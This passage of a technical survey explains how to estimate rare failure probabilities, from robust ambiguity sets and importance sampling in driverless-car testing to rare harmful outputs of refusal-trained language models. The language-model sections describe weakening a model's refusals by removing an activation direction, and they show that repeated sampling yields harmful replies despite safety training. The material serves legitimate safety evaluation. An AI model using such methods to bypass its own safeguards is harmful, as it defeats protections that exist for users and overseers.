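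Jin and colleagues found a better guide in people's recorded traits. On a standardised scale, the sites usually differed more in these traits than in how people with the same traits responded, so the measurable difference in traits served as a rough upper limit on the hidden difference in responses. Ranges built on this rule were reliable and much narrower. An evaluator might try the same approach when a system moves to a new city, but the rule comes from experiments that were meant to be identical across sites. Jin and colleagues do not expect it to hold where someone changes conditions on purpose.

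Two papers from 2026 choose the set's size from a record of past errors. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses a high quantile of earlier forecast errors, so that the set would have been large enough on, say, 95% of past occasions. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* checks how often the worst-case figure was high enough on held-out batches of data. The second method is closer to what a safety evaluator needs, because a worst-case figure can be high enough even if the set does not contain the true distribution. Both methods help only if future changes resemble past ones.

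If conditions are stable and the only doubt about $P$ comes from a limited sample, the evaluator can calculate the size of the plausible range from sampling error. If a sample of 10,000 situations contains one extreme situation, the true share of extreme situations is, with 95% confidence, at most about 4.7 times the observed share. If a sample of a million contains 100, the factor is only about 1.2. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) applies the same idea to whole distributions, using a Wasserstein set around the sample large enough to contain the true distribution with a chosen confidence. This set shrinks towards a single distribution as data accumulate, so it gives no protection against a change in conditions.

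### Plausibility contours

Banks face a similar problem when they test whether they could survive a crisis. Regulators ask for scenarios that are both severe and plausible. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, measure plausibility by the distance of a scenario $r$ from the average $\mu$:

$$\text{Maha}(r) = \sqrt{(r-\mu)^{T}\, \text{Cov}^{-1}\, (r-\mu)}.$$

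The Mahalanobis distance measures how many standard deviations a scenario is from the average, allowing for correlations through the covariance matrix $\text{Cov}$. If interest rates and output usually fall together, a scenario in which both fall is closer to the average than one in which they move equally far in opposite directions. Scenarios at the same distance form a contour. The tester picks a limit $k$ and searches for the worst outcome among all scenarios within distance $k$.

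Breuer and colleagues applied this to loans worth 1 million euros in Swiss francs, on which the bank expected a profit of about 16,000. A tester might choose a 3% fall in economic output as the crisis. That is extreme, 5.42 standard deviations from the average, but it reduced expected profit for the riskier borrowers only to 15,950. The worst scenario at the same distance produced a loss of about 98,000, mainly because of the exchange rate, which the hand-picked scenario had not stressed.

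The choice of $k$ can reverse the conclusion. For safer borrowers, the worst scenario within 4 standard deviations was a weaker franc, which reduced profit to 13,859. Within 6, it was a much stronger franc, which raised repayments so much that many borrowers defaulted and the bank lost 135,203. A tester who stopped at 4 would have seen a modest drop in profit and guarded against the wrong currency movement.

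If the plausible region is chosen to contain, say, 95% of all scenarios, the worst case can depend on how many variables are used to describe them. Breuer and colleagues describe two managers who choose the region this way for the same bonds, one using 150 variables to describe the market and the other 310. The second manager's worst loss is 1.4 times as high. If the variables follow a normal distribution, a region containing 95% of scenarios has to extend 13.4 standard deviations with 150 variables and 18.8 with 310. Fixing $k$ avoids this problem, but with 150 variables a typical day is already about 12 standard deviations from the average, so a limit of 6 would exclude almost everything that actually happens. Anyone who describes traffic scenes with hundreds of variables would have the same difficulty.

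### When the size is arbitrary

Without evidence about past changes, the size of the set is a guess, and in the three-class example that guess can put the result anywhere from 0.003% to 20%. Even a well-chosen size tends to give a figure that is too high, because real changes do not usually concentrate on the system's weak points. If a bad winter made hard situations ten times as common but left extreme ones as rare as before, the failure probability would be 0.012%, while a cap of 10 gives 0.03%. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) makes the same point about training, where guarding against unlikely worst cases can reduce performance.

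An evaluator who cannot justify a particular size of change can instead ask how large a change would make the system unacceptable. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000, the original system in the three-class example stays within it up to a cap of about 33, and the rival up to about 17. Li and colleagues suggest reporting this as the smallest group of situations that still gets acceptable performance, here about 3% and 6% of use. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) extends the idea to changes in the inputs themselves as well as their frequencies, since a model that copes with one can still be vulnerable to the other. Someone still has to judge whether a 33-fold change could happen, but they can judge that specific number with the test results available.

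### Changes that the set leaves out

A set that is too large exaggerates the worst case, but leaving out the change that really happens can make the result falsely reassuring. If a situation has probability zero under $P$, multiplying by the cap $\Gamma$ leaves it at zero, however large $\Gamma$ is. A cap applied to Waymo's record in four cities therefore allows for more driving in Austin, which is one of the four, but not for a move to Atlanta, which isn't. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department, so emergency department data cannot show how a model would handle them.

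Kullback–Leibler sets have the same limitation. For a continuous quantity such as speed, a Kullback–Leibler set around a sample never contains the true distribution, because it allows only the exact values in the sample. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) recommends Wasserstein sets for rare events partly because they can give some probability to events missing from the data.

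Suppose the three-class system also faces a fourth class of situations that no one has recorded, in which it always fails. If the evaluator places this class 10 units from ordinary situations and allows a Wasserstein distance of 0.01, up to 0.1% of use could shift to it. That shift alone would raise the failure probability to more than 30 times its value under $P$. But to get this figure, the evaluator has to think of the fourth class, decide how far away it is, and test the system in it.

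## Rare-event simulation

Rare-event simulation uses severe tests to estimate the probability of failure in ordinary use. A failure search can find crashes quickly but doesn't show how often they happen, and a worst-case figure describes conditions that may never occur. The main method of rare-event simulation is importance sampling, which draws tests from a proposal distribution $q$ and weights the results to correct for the difference between $q$ and $P$.

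### Weighting the failures

Suppose the tester draws $n$ situations $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ from $q$. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the system fails in test $i$ and 0 if it passes. The estimate of the failure probability in use is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i.$$

The ratio $P(x)/q(x)$ is the weight. If a situation appears a thousand times as often in the tests as in use, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average because $q$ cancels:

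$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{q(x)} f(x)\right] = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\, f(x) = \sum_x P(x) f(x) = p.$$

The cancellation requires $q(x) > 0$ wherever $P(x)f(x) > 0$, so every situation that can occur in use and make the system fail must have some chance of appearing in the test. If $q$ meets this condition, the choice of $q$ affects only how much the estimate varies from one batch of tests to the next.

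Take the three-class example, with 10,000 tests in each class. On average the system fails 2,000 times in extreme situations, 10 times in hard ones and 0.01 times in ordinary ones, a raw failure rate of 6.7%. Each class makes up a third of the tests, so the weights are 0.0003 for extreme failures (0.0001 divided by a third), 0.0297 for hard ones and 2.97 for ordinary ones. The weighted failures add up to

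$$2{,}000 \times 0.0003 + 10 \times 0.0297 + 0.01 \times 2.97 \approx 0.927.$$

Dividing by 30,000 tests gives 3.09 in 100,000, which is the failure probability under $P$.

### Choosing the proposal

The variance of a single weighted result is

$$\sum_x \frac{P(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)} - p^2.$$

Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimator's variance is smallest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. The best proposal therefore favours situations that are common or likely to cause a failure, but it weights them by only the square root of the failure probability $f(x)$. In the example, an extreme situation is 200 times as likely to cause a failure as a hard one, but the best proposal increases its frequency only about 14 times as much.

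The table compares four ways of dividing the tests. The last column shows how many tests are needed for a 95% confidence interval that extends about 20% either side of the estimate.

| Tests drawn from | Ordinary, hard and extreme tests | Average estimate per 100,000 | Reduction in variance | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating distribution $P$ | 99%, 0.99%, 0.01% | 3.09 | None | 3,100,000 |
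| Equal shares | 33%, 33%, 33% | 3.09 | 9.5-fold | 330,000 |
| Best proposal | 73%, 23%, 3% | 3.09 | 17-fold | 180,000 |
| Extreme situations only | 0%, 0%, 100% | 2.00 | Not comparable | No number is enough |

The best proposal draws only 3% of the tests from extreme situations, which cause nearly two thirds of failures, and 73% from ordinary ones, which cause 3%. The system fails so often in extreme situations that a few tests are enough to measure its failure rate there. In ordinary situations it fails once in a million tests, but that one failure changes the estimate a great deal. In the batch of 30,000 tests above, there is a 99% chance that the system never fails in an ordinary situation, and the estimate is then typically about 3% too low. In the other 1% of batches, a single ordinary failure makes the estimate about four times too high.

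A tester who already has good evidence that ordinary situations are safe can save many more tests by leaving those situations out. Dividing the tests between hard and extreme situations in the best proportion reduces the variance about 240-fold, and the estimate is only 3% too low. But getting that evidence from tests alone would take about three million passes in ordinary situations.

Testing only extreme situations biases the estimate because it misses the 35% of failures that happen in the other two classes. More tests of the same kind will not reveal them.

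If the starting situation completely determines the outcome, $f(x)$ is always 0 or 1 and the best proposal draws only situations that fail. Every weight then equals $p$, so a single test gives the exact answer. The tester can't use this proposal without already knowing $p$, but *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) approximates it with the cross-entropy method. The tester runs a batch of simulations, finds the most dangerous ones (usually 1% to 20% of the batch), shifts the proposal towards them and repeats. In simulated highway traffic with a camera-based driving system, this produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as ordinary sampling.

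### Learning from weaker versions

The best proposal depends on $f$, which the tester doesn't know. A neural network could learn to predict $f$ from earlier tests, but a reliable system provides very few failures to learn from. For example, the simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested fell so rarely that a test with as many attempts as its training (under 300,000) would produce only two or three falls.

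The researchers trained the predictor on weaker versions of the same controller. The humanoid fell much more often early in training, and the developers already had a record of those falls. The network learned to predict failure from the starting pose and the stage of training, so the tester could use it to predict the finished controller's failures. The proposal distribution depends only on the relative sizes of the predictions for different poses, so it stays the same even if every prediction is a hundred times too high. For this to work, the finished controller has to fail in roughly the same kinds of situation as the earlier versions did.

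To estimate the failure probability, the tester draws a situation from $P$ and accepts it with probability $\sqrt{\hat{f}(x)}$, where $\hat{f}$ is the prediction. If the tester rejects it, drawing another costs almost nothing, because the system runs only on accepted situations. After $T$ runs, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = Z \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{c_i}{\sqrt{\hat{f}(x_i)}}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\sqrt{\hat{f}(x)}\right].$$

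The tester calculates $Z$ by averaging over a large sample from $P$, again without running the system.

Uesato and colleagues tried this on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall. The first two rows below show medians over five controllers. The last two show the number of tests at which 95% of estimates were within a factor of three of the true failure probability.

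| Measure | Random tests | Tests guided by the predictor | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 |
| Finding a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 |
| Estimating the rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 |
| Estimating the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 |

The speed-ups are much larger for finding a failure than for estimating the failure rate, because a search can stop at the first failure while an estimate needs enough failures of every important kind. The savings in time are also smaller than the savings in tests. Finding a fall took 77 hours with random tests and 6 minutes with the predictor, but training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the overall speed-up was 61-fold.

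The estimates are convincing because Uesato and colleagues could check them against 5 million ordinary tests of the car and 20 million of the humanoid. A tester who needs importance sampling because ordinary testing would take too many runs cannot make that check. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the number of tests, and using the estimate from the ordinary tests if they produce at least several failures.

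They also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid. 36 of the versions never fell in random tests, so the tester could not tell which of those was safest. Using the predictor, the tester picked a version more than three times as robust as the one chosen by random testing.

### Ordinary traffic with a few hostile moves

In these experiments the tester chose only the starting situation. In a traffic simulation, every surrounding car makes a new choice each second, and the weight of a run is the product of $P/q$ over all the choices the tester altered. Altering many choices makes this product vary enormously. If a run contains 100 altered choices, each with a weight of 0.8 or 1.2, its total weight can range from about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ to about $8 \times 10^{7}$. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) argue in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems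 using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that existing importance sampling methods do not scale to systems that make long sequences of decisions.

Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by altering very few choices. They note that 91.5% of fatal injuries in American traffic crashes in 2018 happened in crashes involving only one or two vehicles, so most of the surrounding traffic can behave normally. Their naturalistic and adversarial driving environment starts from the highway simulator described earlier, in which each car draws its manoeuvres from recorded frequencies. Every second, the program calculates the *criticality* of each manoeuvre $u$ that a surrounding car could make, given the positions and speeds $s$ of all the cars:

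$$V(u \mid s) = P(u \mid s) \times P(\text{crash} \mid s, u).$$

The second factor depends on how the car under test will react, which the tester cannot know in advance. The program therefore uses a surrogate, a simple model of how a driverless car might behave. The surrounding car with the highest total criticality becomes the challenger, and all the others drive normally. The challenger's manoeuvre comes from the mixture

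$$q(u \mid s) = \varepsilon\, P(u \mid s) + (1-\varepsilon)\, \frac{V(u \mid s)}{\sum_{u'} V(u' \mid s)}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the challenger follows the recorded frequencies half the time and otherwise chooses among dangerous manoeuvres in proportion to their criticality. Following the recorded frequencies half the time keeps every recorded manoeuvre possible, so the estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate is poor. It also limits the weight of any single choice to $1/\varepsilon = 2$, although the product over ten such choices could still exceed 1,000.

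Feng and colleagues tested two driving programs, one built from standard formulas for following and changing lanes and one trained by reinforcement learning. For every mile driven, the simulation altered about six of the 350 to 380 manoeuvres by nearby vehicles. The learned program crashed in 4.6% of the 400-metre tests. After weighting, its crash rate was about one per 1.54 million miles, or one per 6 million tests, so crashes were nearly 300,000 times as frequent in the altered traffic as in ordinary simulation. The weighted rates for five types of crash matched those from ordinary simulation within the study's margin of error.

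To reach the same precision, the learned program needed 141 million tests in ordinary traffic but 23,200 in altered traffic, a reduction of about 6,000-fold. The reduction for the other program was about 500-fold. Much of the difference arises because the learned program crashed only a third as often as the other program, which makes ordinary testing slower. The surrogate used the same standard formulas as the other program, so that program's weak points were unusually easy to predict. The learned program's result is therefore better evidence that the method can work on an unfamiliar system.

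These savings depend on knowing which manoeuvres are dangerous. Feng and colleagues learned this for one car following another, then combined the results to approximate other encounters. Learning it directly in complex traffic is difficult because crashes are so rare that a learning program hardly ever receives a useful reward. Dense reinforcement learning addresses this by removing the moments that carry no danger from the training data and joining up the rest (*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, 2024). If only five seconds of a ten-minute drive affected whether a crash happened, the program learns from five decisions instead of 600.

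Researchers at the University of Michigan trained virtual drivers with dense reinforcement learning, then tested real cars against them on an urban and a highway test track. The university's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports 99.99% fewer test miles, equivalent to a 10,000-fold speed-up. Its headline gives a thousandfold reduction in time and cost.

### Testing a complete driving program

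Liu and colleagues used the naturalistic and adversarial environment in their 2026 assessment of Autoware, alongside a test of basic skills. The skills test resembles a driving exam and covers 14 skills, such as turning left across oncoming traffic. Testers rated each case by comparing how hard the car would have to brake with how hard people brake in recordings. They left out trivial cases and unavoidable collisions and concentrated on the riskiest of the rest. They ran each of these three times, and a single collision meant failing the skill.

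Autoware passed 6 of the 14 tests. It had a collision in 79% of runs where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. It also failed the left-turn test, but with collisions in only 2.6% of runs. Neither percentage estimates the collision rate in real use, because the testers chose the cases for risk and coverage and did not weight the results back to $P$.

Liu and colleagues estimated the crash rate using importance sampling. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated version of Mcity, the university's test track, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The simulation took about 936 hours on several cloud computers. After weighting, the estimate was the rate given earlier, about 3 crashes per thousand miles, or 1,000 times the human rate.

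Importance sampling is hardly necessary to estimate the crash rate of a car this unsafe. It would crash about 100 times in 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. A car as safe as a human driver would need 33 million miles for the same precision. The assessment is therefore better evidence that the method can run on a complete driving program than that it can measure a very low crash rate. Simulating Autoware for 33,000 miles in ordinary traffic would also be a useful check on the weighted estimate.

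The crashes included head-on, sideswipe, angle and rear-end collisions. Liu and colleagues describe three faults. In the first, Autoware got stuck at a small roundabout after changing its path to avoid a car that had edged in front of it. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, so a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed it. In the second, Autoware had the right of way in a roundabout and reacted to aggressive drivers only once they were in its path, which led to several crashes. In the third, it stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic signals.

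The reported crash rate does not include crashes caused by perception errors, because the testers gave Autoware the exact positions of surrounding objects, bypassing its cameras and other sensors. Liu and colleagues also ran Autoware in a real car on the track, with simulated traffic around it. They saw similar kinds of crashes, but meant the laps as a demonstration and did not estimate a crash rate from them.

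### Multilevel splitting

Another way to reach rare failures is to divide the path to failure into stages. Suppose $d$ is the smallest gap between two vehicles during a run. The tester sets a series of shrinking thresholds $\epsilon_0 > \epsilon_1 > \cdots > \epsilon_K$, where $\epsilon_0$ is infinite and a gap below $\epsilon_K$ counts as a failure. As Corso and colleagues explain, the failure probability is then a product of much larger probabilities:

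$$P(d < \epsilon_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(d < \epsilon_k \mid d < \epsilon_{k-1}).$$

The tester begins with runs drawn from $P$, discards those that stayed above the first threshold, and replaces them with copies of those that passed below it. In the version that *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) describes, each copy restarts partway through the run, so its later events can differ from the original's. The tester then repeats the process with the next threshold.

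If one run in ten gets through at each of five stages, the failure probability is 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 runs at each stage, the tester needs 5,000 in total. If the runs were independent, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 2.2 million ordinary runs. Copies of the same run are not independent, so the actual reduction in runs is smaller.

Splitting needs neither a proposal distribution nor weights. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) argues that this helps splitting find different kinds of failure when there are many variables. But it needs a score that shows how close each run came to failure. Uesato and colleagues rejected methods that need such a score because their tests recorded only whether the system had failed. A distance score would also give little warning of a fault like Autoware's at the small roundabout, where the software got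 stuck.

### Missed failures and large weights

A poor proposal can give a precise-looking estimate that is badly wrong. In the three-class example, a tester who runs 10,000 tests of only extreme situations will estimate about 2 failures in 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval of only 4% either side. The true rate is about 3.09 in 100,000, and the tester would see no sign of a problem in the results. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves that a proposal that misses part of the failure region can systematically underestimate the failure rate even though the measured error looks acceptable.

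Adapting the proposal to earlier results can lead to the same mistake. The tester finds one kind of failure, moves the tests towards it and becomes less likely to find the others. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three separate failure regions, in which adaptive methods can easily overlook the third as failures become rarer. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), Arief, Bai and colleagues try to prevent this by training a neural network to map the failure region before choosing the proposal. They aim for a reliable bound on the failure probability, which is easier to guarantee than an accurate estimate.

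Drawing some tests from $P$, as Feng and colleagues do, removes the bias, but the estimate from a single batch may still be misleading. Suppose the tester draws half of 10,000 tests from $P$ and half from the extreme class. In about 95% of batches, the system doesn't fail in any ordinary or hard situation, and the estimate is still about a third too low. Most of the other batches contain one such failure, and its weight of about 2 makes the estimate roughly seven times too high. The average over many batches is correct, but a tester usually has only one batch. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns of the same problem when testers apply importance sampling to the outputs of language models.

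Large weights also affect which proposal is best. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the number of tests needed is roughly $e^D$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target distribution (here, the distribution of failures in use) from the proposal. In the three-class example, the formula gives about 32,400 tests when sampling from $P$, 57 with equal shares and 280 with the variance-minimising proposal.

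Equal shares therefore do better than the variance-minimising proposal by this measure. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains why the two criteria can rank proposals differently. A few very large weights can dominate the variance, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the influence of large ones. In this example the large weights belong to ordinary failures, which cause only 3% of the risk. Equal shares are better for a rough estimate from a few hundred tests, and the variance-minimising proposal is better for a precise estimate from hundreds of thousands.

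Researchers are also working on error bounds that hold for a limited number of tests. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with such a bound. These bounds account for sampling error, but they depend on the stated $P$ being correct.

### When the operating distribution is wrong

Importance sampling corrects for the difference between $q$ and $P$, but not for errors in $P$ itself. If extreme situations make up 0.1% of use in the three-class example, not the assumed 0.01%, they cause 200 failures per million situations instead of 20, and the total is about 211 instead of 30.9. The true failure probability is then about 6.8 times the estimate, however many tests the tester runs. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is meaningful only as far as the tester can estimate the distribution of ordinary traffic.

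Naturalistic testing in the same simulator would give the same wrong answer. Importance sampling, however, produces many results from extreme situations. If better data on how often these situations occur become available, the tester can reweight the results to update the estimate without running the system again. The tester can also try several plausible frequencies and report how much the estimate changes.

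In traffic simulations, errors in $P$ can multiply. If a crash requires three dangerous manoeuvres in a row, and real drivers make each one twice as often as drivers in the simulator, the crash is eight times as common as estimated. The frequencies of dangerous manoeuvres are also the hardest to measure. Feng and colleagues had more than 186 million data points but only about 14,000 lane changes, which they had to divide among many combinations of speed and distance. If a manoeuvre never appears in the recordings for a given situation, its simulated probability there is zero. Its criticality is also zero, so the challenger never tries it, however dangerous it would be.

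## Estimating rare outputs of language models

A traffic simulator takes its probabilities from recordings, and those for the rarest events may be badly wrong. Language models avoid part of this problem. A model writes a reply by repeatedly drawing the next token (a word or part of a word) from probabilities it has just calculated. A tester who can read those probabilities can work out exactly how likely any particular reply to a given prompt is, but still has to estimate what people will ask.

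### One prompt, many replies

Testing a language model thus involves two distributions: the operating distribution $P$ over prompts, and the model's own distribution over the replies it may give to each prompt. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with reply $y$, and let $h(x,y)$ be 1 if that reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The chance that the prompt produces a harmful reply is

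$$f(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, h(x,y),$$

and the failure probability in use is the average of $f(x)$ over $P$.

Drawing prompts from $P$ and sampling one reply to each, as in deployment simulation, gives an unbiased estimate of that average but doesn't show how the risk is spread over the prompts. Suppose model A always gives a harmful reply to 1 prompt in 100 and never to the others, while model B has a 1% chance of giving one to any prompt. With one reply per prompt, both fail about 1% of the time. If people send every prompt 100 times, A will still have given harmful replies to 1% of the prompts, but B will have given them to about 63%. A developer could block the prompts that cause A's harmful replies, but anyone could get a harmful reply from B by repeating a prompt enough times.

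Many safety tests miss even more because they use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. The model then gives the same reply every time it sees a given prompt, so a harmful reply with a 1% chance in normal use may never appear in the test.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on five models trained to refuse harmful requests. The 313 harmful requests came from a public benchmark and were used without any jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's safeguards). A judge model labelled each reply as harmful or not.

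| Model | Prompts with a harmful greedy reply | Prompts with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% is a share of prompts, not of replies. A prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 attempts. The figure is therefore sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, 63% of prompts would appear to fail even with a perfectly safe model. But the judge flagged replies to only 17.9% of prompts for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms cannot explain most of the 74% unless the judge makes many more mistakes on Llama's replies.

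The number of replies per prompt also affected which model looked safer. With few replies, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer prompts than Qwen2.5-7B did, but with 1,000 replies per prompt, Llama responded harmfully to more.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

A developer may be able to test 1,000 prompts before release, but users will send millions, so the riskiest prompt they send will probably be riskier than any the developer tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts how much riskier by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts tested.

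The tester starts by measuring each prompt's chance $f$ of a bad output. This is more informative than a pass or a fail, because two prompts that never failed in the test can still have very different chances. The tester then converts each chance to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln f),$$

which rises as $f$ rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that among the riskiest prompts the logarithm of this share follows a straight line,

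$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where $a$ is negative. The tester fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores. To forecast the riskiest prompt among $n$, the tester sets $S = 1/n$, solves for the score and converts it back to a probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad f_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

Under this formula, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies the logarithm of $f_n$ by the same factor, which is less than 1. Suppose the top 1-in-100 prompt has a chance of 1 in a million and the top 1-in-1,000 prompt a chance of 1 in 10,000. The power of ten has gone from −6 to −4, so each further tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies it by two thirds.

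| Prompt | Chance of a bad output | As a power of ten | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | $10^{-6}$ | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | $10^{-4}$ | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | $10^{-2.67}$ | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | $10^{-1.78}$ | Forecast |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard patterns. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel pattern by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. This analogy is a reason to try the pattern but doesn't prove that it holds.

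The fitted tail can also forecast the chance of at least one bad output when each of $n$ prompts gets one reply:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - f(x_i)\bigr).$$

The probability that at least one prompt produces a rare output can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the output, it is about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

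To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They measured each prompt's risk for two Claude models and their base versions, then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000.

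The average error over all these forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average.

The method erred mostly on the cautious side, underestimating the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so both were biased, but a developer who wants to avoid false reassurance would prefer the method that tends to overestimate risk.

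In these experiments, $f$ was usually the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a model can calculate in a single pass. Real replies can convey the same information in many other ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and looking for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt's chance of producing the keyword would exceed 50%. The researchers also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, and the forecasts were similarly accurate. However, a model's choice on such a question may not match what it would do in practice.

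### When deployment contains a new kind of prompt

The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test prompts from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that people may find new uses for a model and attackers may adapt to it.

The forecast can fail even if the assumption holds, because a small sample may miss an entire kind of prompt. In the example above, suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual phrasing that succeeds half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no prompts with that phrasing. The tester would then forecast a 1.7% chance of success for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts, but about ten of them would have a 50% chance.

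Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

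This contrasts with the findings of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts erred mostly by overestimating risk. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the usual way of fitting the line tends to make forecasts too high when the tail is straight. A tail that bends towards higher risk, or a kind of prompt missing from the test, pushes forecasts towards being too low. The prompts in the earlier study came from a single instruction for each topic, so they were probably more alike than prompts in real traffic. A developer forecasting for real traffic should therefore not assume that any errors will overestimate risk.

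Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its riskiest prompts fall closer to the line. On WildChat, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model otherwise. They warn that training against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

### Sampling from a less safe version

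Extrapolation needs $f(x)$ for each test prompt, and measuring a chance of 1 in 10,000 by ordinary sampling takes hundreds of thousands of replies. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling, where the proposal distribution is a less safe version of the same model.

They make this version without further training. They record the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction while the model runs makes it refuse less often. The tester samples replies from the altered model and weights each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If half the replies are harmful and each harmful one is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original, the original model's estimated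 probability of giving a harmful reply is 1 in 10,000.

The weight is a product over the reply's tokens, so it can vary enormously, as in a long traffic simulation. To limit this, Angell and colleagues blend the altered model's probabilities with the original's. They can also use the altered model to generate only the opening of a reply and the original to generate the rest. The later tokens then have the same probability under the sampling method as under the original model, so they don't affect the weight. Switching models this way often makes sense for refusals, because a model that has begun to help is likely to continue. They use a trial on 10% of the prompts to choose how strongly to alter the model, how much to blend and when to switch.

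Estimates from 500 to 1,000 replies per prompt generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies, so the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But the comparison is a weak check on the smallest probabilities. A prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply produces one such reply in 10,000 on average, so the estimate from ordinary replies is very rough. Angell and colleagues also left out prompts for which that estimate was zero. Some of their own estimates are below 1 in 100 billion, which the experiment could not confirm.

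The approach requires access to the model's weights and some harmful replies to tune the proposal. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* removes the need for harmful replies by training the proposal on a separate signal that indicates progress towards the rare event. It reports an efficiency gain of over 800 times for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, after accounting for training. The researchers could independently establish the true probabilities of these events, such as the presence of particular tokens, and the larger of the two models had only about 2.6 billion parameters. The result is therefore good evidence that the method can estimate very small probabilities, but weaker evidence that it would work for harmful behaviour in a large model.

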